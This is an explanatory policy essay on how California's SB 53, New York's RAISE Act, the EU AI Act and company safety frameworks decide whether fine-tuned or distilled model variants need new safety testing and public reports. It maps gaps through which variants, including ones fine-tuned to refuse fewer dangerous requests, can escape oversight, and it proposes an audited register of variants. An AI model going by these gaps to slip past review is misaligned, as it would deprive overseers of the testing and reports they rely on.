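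A developer deploying a variant that counts as a frontier model must publish a transparency report only if the variant is "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

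The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This fits the bill's general approach. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

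Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so neither the law nor a company document has to explain what "substantially modified" means for them.

A company need not publish a report on variants that only its staff use, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

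### How company rules could fill the gap

A definition could naturally draw on the frameworks' existing rules for changed models. Google's test is whether a new version is materially more capable, Anthropic's is whether it is significantly more capable, and Microsoft's is whether its risk profile has materially changed. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the test is whether the earlier justification still holds.

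These rules could lead to different results for the same variant. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model no more capable but makes it refuse fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic's rule for public releases would not apply, because it depends only on capability. Google considers safeguards after it finds a material increase in capability, so it might not consider them here. Microsoft could reasonably decide that the risk profile had changed. If the companies used these rules to interpret SB 53, one could publish a new report and another none, and both might be complying with the law.

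There is a good argument for giving developers this freedom. A fixed figure for added computation would miss most fine-tuning, as the early frameworks' triggers did, and a fixed benchmark score would soon be out of date. But California could have let developers choose their own criterion and still required it to be measurable. Under the current law, developers can replace "substantially" with "significantly" or "materially", which are no clearer.

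The law limits what a developer can do with its definition. A large developer must follow its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Vague wording makes a violation hard to establish, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards showed.

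Even when SB 53 requires a report, the developer only has to summarize the assessments it conducted under its own framework. If the framework lets the developer reuse the parent model's results for a coding version, the report can be short. The law therefore makes this reuse more visible but doesn't restrict it.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would probably cover a search assistant that repeats one public page, but it is much harder to apply to a research agent that combines details from fifty papers into a plan that none of them contains.

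### Small models below California's threshold

The phone model is not a frontier model under California's SB 53. Its own training used less than 0.2 percent of the threshold amount of computation. SB 53 has no rule on distillation, but even if the developer had to count the computation used to run the parent model, the total would be only about a fifth of the threshold.

The result could change if the developer created the phone model by removing parts of the parent and training what was left. The phone model would then arguably be a modification of an earlier foundation model, so the parent's training run would count. Two phone models of the same size and ability could have different legal positions because one started with some of the parent's weights and the other with random ones.

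The rule that reasonably excludes a weak phone model can also exclude much more capable models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, High in biology and cybersecurity. If a developer distilled a similar model into new weights using less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not require a report on it, whatever rating the developer gave it.

California's legislators narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the threshold, but acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier might later pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must also review the two definitions of developers, but the law does not require it to review the term "substantially modified".

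### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature originally passed it, defined two kinds of frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The other was a model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million.

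The bill defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model with a larger model or its output, where the smaller model has "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition would have excluded most phone models, which are far weaker than the models they are distilled from. It fit mid-priced models that have much of a flagship's ability.

The $5 million minimum would also have been difficult to apply. The bill counted the cost of the "final training run" at average cloud prices, without specifying whether this included running the parent model. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training the hypothetical phone model would cost about $250,000, or about $28 million if the cost of running the parent were included. A student with 100 billion weights, trained on the same text, would cost about $8 million even without the parent's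 share, so it would have been covered if its abilities were close enough to the parent's.

Only a model distilled directly from a frontier model of the first kind counted, so a model distilled from another distilled model would not have been covered. The duties also applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on such training. They would usually not have applied to a company that cheaply distilled another company's frontier model.

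Besides a published summary, the bill would have required developers of covered models to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would also have barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When testing a model, they would have had to consider whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model.

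The amended law omits the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

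The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier provisions with a definition of a frontier model that matches California's. It covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and no longer mentions distillation or computing cost. An early summary in the National Law Review lists distilled models, but it describes the definition that the amendments removed.

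According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's law closely follows California's in many respects, with additions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight. Both laws require developers to report on a "substantially modified version" of a model, and neither defines the phrase. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October 2026, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it decides whether a version is substantially modified, while California's law does not include the words "in detail".

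New York is also better placed to clarify when fine-tuning becomes a substantial modification. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, so it could do this without waiting for the legislature. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

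### Versions of one model in the European Union

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. For models with "systemic risk", it adds duties to assess and reduce risks. A model is presumed to fall into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Any further development by the original developer, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) interprets this to mean that the original developer's fine-tuning never creates a new model.

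The hypothetical coding version is therefore the same model as its parent. The developer doesn't have to start again with each product version, but it also can't treat the coding version as too minor for the law to cover. It has to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Releasing a coding version to millions of people could easily be a key decision, but the guidelines do not define the term.

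The lifecycle rule also applies to a parent model that starts below the threshold. Developers should track a model's total computation throughout its lifecycle. If it crosses 10^25 operations, or they learn that it will, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. A long run of reinforcement learning could therefore bring an existing model into the systemic-risk category.

The phone model is harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation and quantization among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another, so it defines a model broadly. Under that definition, a student model that a developer distills from its own parent model belongs to the parent's lifecycle. But a student trained from random weights could also have its own foundational training run, which would begin a new lifecycle.

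The guidelines' annex on computation appears to allow for a distilled model being either the same model as its parent or a different one. Under the annex, developers should not count the computation used to train the parent in a distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". They must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they later discard.

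If the phone model is a separate model, the law presumes that it has systemic risk, because training it and running the parent take about 2.02 × 10^25 operations in total. With the same amount of text, the total would exceed the threshold of 10^25 for any parent with more than about 490 billion weights. The phone model's size would hardly affect the total. If the developer published the parent's outputs, it would no longer have to count the computation used to generate them, and the total would fall far below the threshold.

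The developer could challenge the presumption by showing that the phone model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects such a challenge to include actual or forecast benchmark results, and it does not accept safeguards as a reason for removing a model from the category. The challenge should succeed for a weak phone model, but it would be much harder to make for a mid-priced student model that performed nearly as well as the flagship.

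### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply when a company modifies another developer's model for itself. The Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a threshold of one-third of the original training computation. If C is the computation used to train the original and M is the computation used to modify it, the company becomes a provider when

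M > C/3.

If another company had made the coding version using 6 × 10^24 operations, it would not have become a provider, because that is 6 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

If the company does not know C and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same coding version would exceed this limit by about 80 percent, so the company could acquire legal duties because the original developer kept C secret. It could avoid them with a credible estimate that the parent took at least 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent in estimates.

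For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^23 operations. Under its framework, Microsoft uses the one-third rule and the higher fallback to decide which fine-tuned models to screen.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but it expects more companies to reach it as they spend more on modifications. It chose a relative figure because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without excessive regulation.

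*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out a weakness in the one-third threshold: lawyers have seen fine-tuning quickly produce a material change in a model's capabilities with a modest data set and far less than a third of the original computation. Experiments also show that training that adds a few percent or less of the original computation can greatly improve a particular skill. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a smaller modification had made a significant difference, but a company planning its work will naturally look at the number first.

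The Commission justifies new duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This suggests that developers should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, much as OpenAI did when it trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model.

A company that crosses the threshold for a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission and take on the corresponding duties, though it only has to document the changes it made. These duties are a heavy burden for an ordinary software company. Drafters of the European code of practice on them wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

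Responsibility is less clear when customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer may count as the one modifying the model, and the result would then be part of the original model's lifecycle.

The one-third test does not fit a student model trained from scratch, because the student isn't a modified copy of its teacher. A company that distilled another company's model would more naturally be the provider of a new model. If Apple trained a student on Gemini's private output, it would probably have to count the computation used to generate that output and train the student, but not the computation used to train Gemini. Apple could therefore have duties under EU law for a model that no safety framework clearly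 covers.

SB 53 treats these companies more leniently. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used enough computation to meet the threshold. This most naturally means the person's own computation, so a company would not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning another developer's frontier model.

### Tests between releases under the Code of Practice

In the EU, a product version from the original developer is not a new model, so releasing it does not place a new model on the market. The rules for testing between launches are therefore especially important. Measure 1.2 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers this testing.

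According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, developers run lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, and monitor it afterwards. The lighter evaluations resemble the screening tests in company frameworks.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognize that they will often need testing methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. An automated test might be conclusive for a model that runs on phones and answers almost no questions about laboratory work, but it would be much less convincing for a coding version whose parent model was just below a cybersecurity threshold.

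Measure 7.6 covers updates to the Model Report, the safety report that a developer gives to the EU's AI Office. These include the six-monthly updates that a developer can skip for "similarly safe or safer" models. OpenAI wrote its own rule for updating reports partly to meet its European duties. That rule depends on whether the original argument for safety still holds, not on the amount of new training.

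Under such a rule, the argument would still hold for the earlier hypothetical coding model, which scored 68 on security tests where concern began at 75. It would fail if the model had scored 76, even though the product group added only 2 percent to the computation. The developer can't know whether the model reaches 75 until it runs the test, so the rule on reports depends on the quality of the lighter evaluations that support it.

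### Deadlines and enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) described that year as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order recalls and impose fines.

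The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Developers that don't sign may get more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle, so the Commission is likely to question them more closely about variants.

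The lifecycle rule also has an awkward effect on deadlines. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. A product version released in late 2026 from a parent that came out in early 2025 might therefore have until August 2027, while a new model released on the same day would have to comply immediately.

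### The coding version and the phone model compared

The table applies the three laws to the hypothetical developer's variants of its own parent model. It includes the student with 100 billion weights because New York's abandoned clause would have mattered most for such a model.

| Variant | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version, 2% more training | Frontier model; public report if "substantially modified" | Same rule, with a detailed explanation of the developer's criterion | Same model as the parent; risk assessment continues |
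| Phone model, 3 billion weights | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Part of the parent's lifecycle, or a separate model presumed to have systemic risk |
| Student with 100 billion weights and abilities close to the parent's | Below the threshold | Below the threshold; the 2025 clause would have covered it | Same two possibilities, with less chance of rebutting the presumption |

How the American laws apply to the coding version depends on how much the developer judges the model to have changed. The EU's rules depend less on that judgment because the developer must keep assessing risks either way, though the developer still has considerable freedom over when and how thoroughly to test.

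The laws differ more on distilled models. European law probably covers both students, though it may treat the weak phone model more strictly than its abilities justify. California and New York cover neither, provided the developer trains them from fresh weights. This omission is minor for the phone model but serious for the larger student, which could cross the same danger thresholds as its parent without either state requiring the developer to publish anything about it.

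## Who decides whether a variant is covered, and what is published

The laws of California, New York and the European Union leave developers considerable freedom to judge how much new testing a variant needs, so it matters who makes that judgment inside a company. OpenAI assigns unclear cases to a panel and Anthropic relies on a single officer, while Google's framework does not name the responsible body. None of the three frameworks requires product groups to report new variants to the people who decide. Outsiders usually learn of a decision only if the developer tests the variant and publishes something about it.

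### Who can stop a release for testing

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a variant when someone thinks it is unclear whether the variant is covered, or after the variant has taken the automated tests required of every covered model. The group makes the final decision on unclear coverage. It can also recommend expert testing or stronger safeguards, but it can't block a launch. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes every release decision and can reject the group's recommendations or act without its participation.

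The framework is not entirely clear on whether leadership can also overrule the panel on coverage. The scope clause makes the panel's determination final, but an appendix gives leadership "all final decisions". Who has the final say matters for a variant because coverage makes the automated tests mandatory, whereas expert testing depends on a recommendation that leadership can reject.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and its chair for one-year terms, so a member who often delayed launches would depend on the executives responsible for those launches for reappointment. OpenAI also asks the panel to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. These powers are a real check on the release of a flagship, but a weaker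 one on a minor coding model that the committee may never hear about.

Anthropic gives most of these powers to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". One such judgment call is whether a coding model is "significantly more capable" than the models Anthropic has already analyzed. A product group at least knows whom to ask, and the officer can presumably withhold approval. But the policy does not explain which deployments are relevant, so a minor variant might never need the officer's approval.

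At Anthropic, the same officer interprets the policy, carries it out and receives reports of violations. To reduce this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously to other people, including an executive who does not work under the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not.

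The officer and the CEO jointly make the final decision on each Risk Report, then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Google's framework has the least detail on governance. Google requires approval from the "appropriate governance function" before it releases a model that has reached a capability threshold, and the framework's governance section consists of three general sentences. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a GovAI staff member, also finds no explanation of what happens when internal teams disagree.

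Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) is more informative. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through separate central risk reviews and other launch forums. A custom Gemini for Search could plausibly take either route, since it may be a new version of a model and is also part of an application, and the report does not make clear which applies. On the application route, reviewers might focus on privacy and harmful content and assume that the parent model's assessment had settled the question of dangerous capabilities.

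### Getting the variant to the decision-maker

All these powers depend on the people who hold them knowing that a variant exists. OpenAI documents the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the panel's decisions and reasons, so the record starts when a case reaches the panel. If a product group considers its variant plainly outside the framework, it has nothing to submit, and the framework does not require it to write down why.

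Employees can help fill this gap. At OpenAI, they can request a summary of test results and of the panel's recommendations, and anyone can report a suspected violation. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations. These channels work best when someone already suspects a problem, since an engineer who doesn't know that a coding model should have had a cybersecurity test has no reason to ask about one.

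Some existing rules come close to a duty to notify. To prepare a Risk Report, Anthropic's staff must list all its public models, and when they justify analyzing models as a group, they give a written reason for not treating a variant separately. But both steps can come months after the variant's release. Anthropic reviews whether its decisions to use certain internal models between reports still appear reasonable. It does not promise a similar review for public variants that it released without a new analysis.

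Google may skip testing a low-risk release only if its governance function decides to. This requirement does not apply to models behind the frontier, which staff may choose whether to check, and Google does not promise a record in either case.

OpenAI already prepares a document that could help product groups. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If the justification for a parent model listed training on security exercises as one of these conditions, a product group planning that training would know to contact the safety team. But OpenAI does not commit to sharing the justification with product groups.

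The companies may well have internal procedures that do more than their frameworks require. Google describes its review of application launches as systematic, and any large developer needs some inventory of the models it runs. Outsiders can't tell whether staff launching a product must report changes to the model's weights, or whether anyone who works on dangerous capabilities sees those reports.

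### Decisions that leave no public trace

Suppose a company releases forty variants in a year and publishes safety results for ten. It may have run screening tests on the other thirty and found nothing of concern. Its safety team may have decided without testing that the framework didn't cover them, or may never have heard of them. These possibilities carry very different risks, but the public record is the same in each case.

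Alarming results are much easier for outsiders to see than decisions not to test a variant. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed Astra's possible Critical rating the day after the company reached that conclusion, almost four weeks before the model's release. A developer has no similar occasion to announce that its safety staff considered an ordinary variant and saw no reason to test it.

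The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex in detail because the system card explained OpenAI's reasoning. When a developer publishes nothing, critics may not know that it made a decision they could challenge, so a developer can attract more criticism by being open.

OpenAI promises to describe the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasoning for the release, but only for "major deployments", a term it does not define. The public may therefore not learn when OpenAI decides that a variant is not a major deployment, or that the framework doesn't cover it.

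The disclosure section of Google's framework is narrower still. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In practice, Google DeepMind publishes full results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, but the framework does not commit Google to publishing either document for a variant.

### From a full card to nothing

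The form of a disclosure affects how easily a reader can find out what the developer tested.

| Form | Examples | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Separate system card | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Usually the results for the variant itself and the reasons for its ratings |
| Addendum to the parent's card | codex-1, GPT-5.2-Codex | Anything from three paragraphs on dangerous capabilities to new results in several areas |
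| Appendix added to the parent's card | Dots (GPT-6 Astra) | Changes in the product, if the reader notices that the card has changed |
| Card that relies on the parent's results | Gemini 3.8 Flash | The developer's conclusion, but not the scores behind it |
| No document at release | GPT-4.1 | At most, the company's public explanation |

Twelve OpenAI releases between February 2025 and November 2026 give a rough idea of the mix. Four had their own cards: deep research, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, although the card for deep research came three weeks late. Six had addenda: codex-1, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1 (two models counted as one release), GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI covered dots in an appendix and released GPT-4.1 without a card, addendum or appendix.

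The tally almost certainly overstates how open OpenAI was, because these are prominent releases and most are easy to identify from the documents OpenAI published about them. A fair count would start from a complete list of variants, including those nobody wrote about, and then look for a document on each.

In its comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, METR counted what the policies promise, which makes it easy to see where one company's commitments are weaker than another's. It did not count releases by form of disclosure. The December 2025 edition also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, which both companies have since replaced.

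### Checks by outsiders

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer made a decision about a variant without judging whether the decision was right. Anthropic appears not to have published any result by early December 2026, and the policy does not require it to.

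Anthropic's own 2024 review suggests what such an exercise can find. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy then required. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause might have required an update. The company judged that all these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

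The missing techniques are the most serious problem for variants, because a parent's result is a poor upper limit on a variant's abilities if testers failed to draw out what the parent could do. The late tests are less important, but they show an advantage of numerical rules. Anybody can check whether a company missed a three-month deadline, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a rule about "significantly more capable" models, because that rule depends on the company's own judgment.

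Outside reviewers can also assess the substance of a developer's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, or by any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. In the original version of its review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. Because Anthropic used one argument for its best model and every weaker one, a gap in that argument affected all of them.

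Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on the August report, noted that the trust had not requested one.

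OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. This provides useful evidence on important models, but it can't catch a variant that OpenAI wrongly left out, because OpenAI chooses which releases they test. Google assesses its own adherence to its framework at least once a year and sends the assessment to internal governance bodies, but does not commit to publishing it.

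### A framework without guarantees?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping criticism of OpenAI's arrangements in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies which actions an object makes possible or easy for people, to sort passages of the framework by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's leadership, advisory panel or board towards an action. The categories ranged from "allow", the weakest, to "demand", the strongest.

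Coggins and colleagues found no demands in the framework. Leadership chooses the panel's members, decides how much money and staff the work receives, and can proceed without the panel. The researchers classify the board's oversight as a request, since the framework provides for it but cannot enforce it. They also compared the framework's three tracked areas with 24 categories of AI risk and found that it gives low priority to 21 of them.

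Their account of who holds power is largely convincing, but their main conclusion, that the framework demands nothing, depends on a very strict standard. They reach it partly because the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company's voluntary policy could demand anything, however firm its wording, so the finding does little to distinguish a strong framework from a weak one. They acknowledge that they studied only one framework and did not systematically examine how it interacts with regulation.

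The study also used an outdated May 2024 announcement to argue that CEO Sam Altman helped lead the board committee that oversees his decisions. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and without Altman as a member. The conflict of interest was therefore smaller than the study suggests, though the committee still has to learn about a decision before it can object.

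As an example of a product version, the study gives Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI models and which the Australian public service uses. Government users of Copilot have no part in OpenAI's decisions and may not know whether its framework led to any tests of the version they use. In the study's vocabulary, the framework "requests" that the Safety Advisory Group settle unclear cases, but not that product groups bring it those cases.

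California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it is uncertain whether this makes OpenAI's coverage rules legally binding. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that meets the requirement. The panel's power over cases where coverage is unclear and the footnote on fine-tuned and distilled models appear only in the older Preparedness Framework. The newer document refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions.

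### A register of variants and a reason for each exemption

The simplest remedy would be an internal log. Before release, the product group would record which model the variant was made from, which of its ancestors most recently had a full capability assessment, what training or compression the group applied, and which tools and safeguards are connected to the product. The safety team would list any tests it ran, or explain why it ran none, and name the person who decided. A shorter version of each entry could go into a public register.

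The entry on safeguards could be as useful as the one on training. In the incident in The Next Web's headline, filters that Anthropic already had were off during 133 million contractor chats. A developer that lists which protections are active on each service is more likely to notice such a gap.

A log would also let an auditor estimate how often exemptions are wrong. If a share q of them are mistaken, the chance that a random sample of n contains no mistakes is about

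(1 − q)^n.

If 10 percent of exemptions were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss every mistake only about 4 percent of the time. If 1 percent were wrong, the same sample would miss them all about 74 percent of the time, and the auditor would need to check about 300 exemptions to reduce that chance to 5 percent. A modest audit could therefore reveal careless exemptions but would probably miss rare errors. To find those, the auditor would do better to check the riskiest cases, such as coding models whose parent models are close to a cybersecurity threshold.

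The time needed to keep the log is a weak objection to it. If each entry took an hour, 500 variants would take less than a third of one employee's working year. Testing would take longer, but the log doesn't require testing every variant. The greater danger is that product groups would copy the same reason from one entry to the next, so someone outside the group should check a sample.

Secrecy is a better objection, at least to a public register. Companies often treat a product's parent model and training method as trade secrets, and a list of untested models could help an attacker choose a target. A developer could publish only the parent, the general kind of change and a broad reason for the exemption, and show the rest to an auditor. Anthropic already does something similar with Risk Reports. When it removes a passage from the public version, it discloses the removal and aims to give a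 brief justification.

How much the process delays a launch depends on when the product group must involve safety staff. If the group had to wait for approval of every 4-bit copy of a model, safety staff would spend their time on harmless cases and launches would slip. If the group notified them when it began training, they could usually decide before the product was ready. Only some variants would have to wait for a screening test, such as those with training in a dangerous field, powerful new tools or fewer safeguards than the parent model. A developer could start with a private log of variants and an audit of a sample, which would avoid most of the confidentiality problem. Outsiders would still need at least a basic public list of variants to know how many had no published results.
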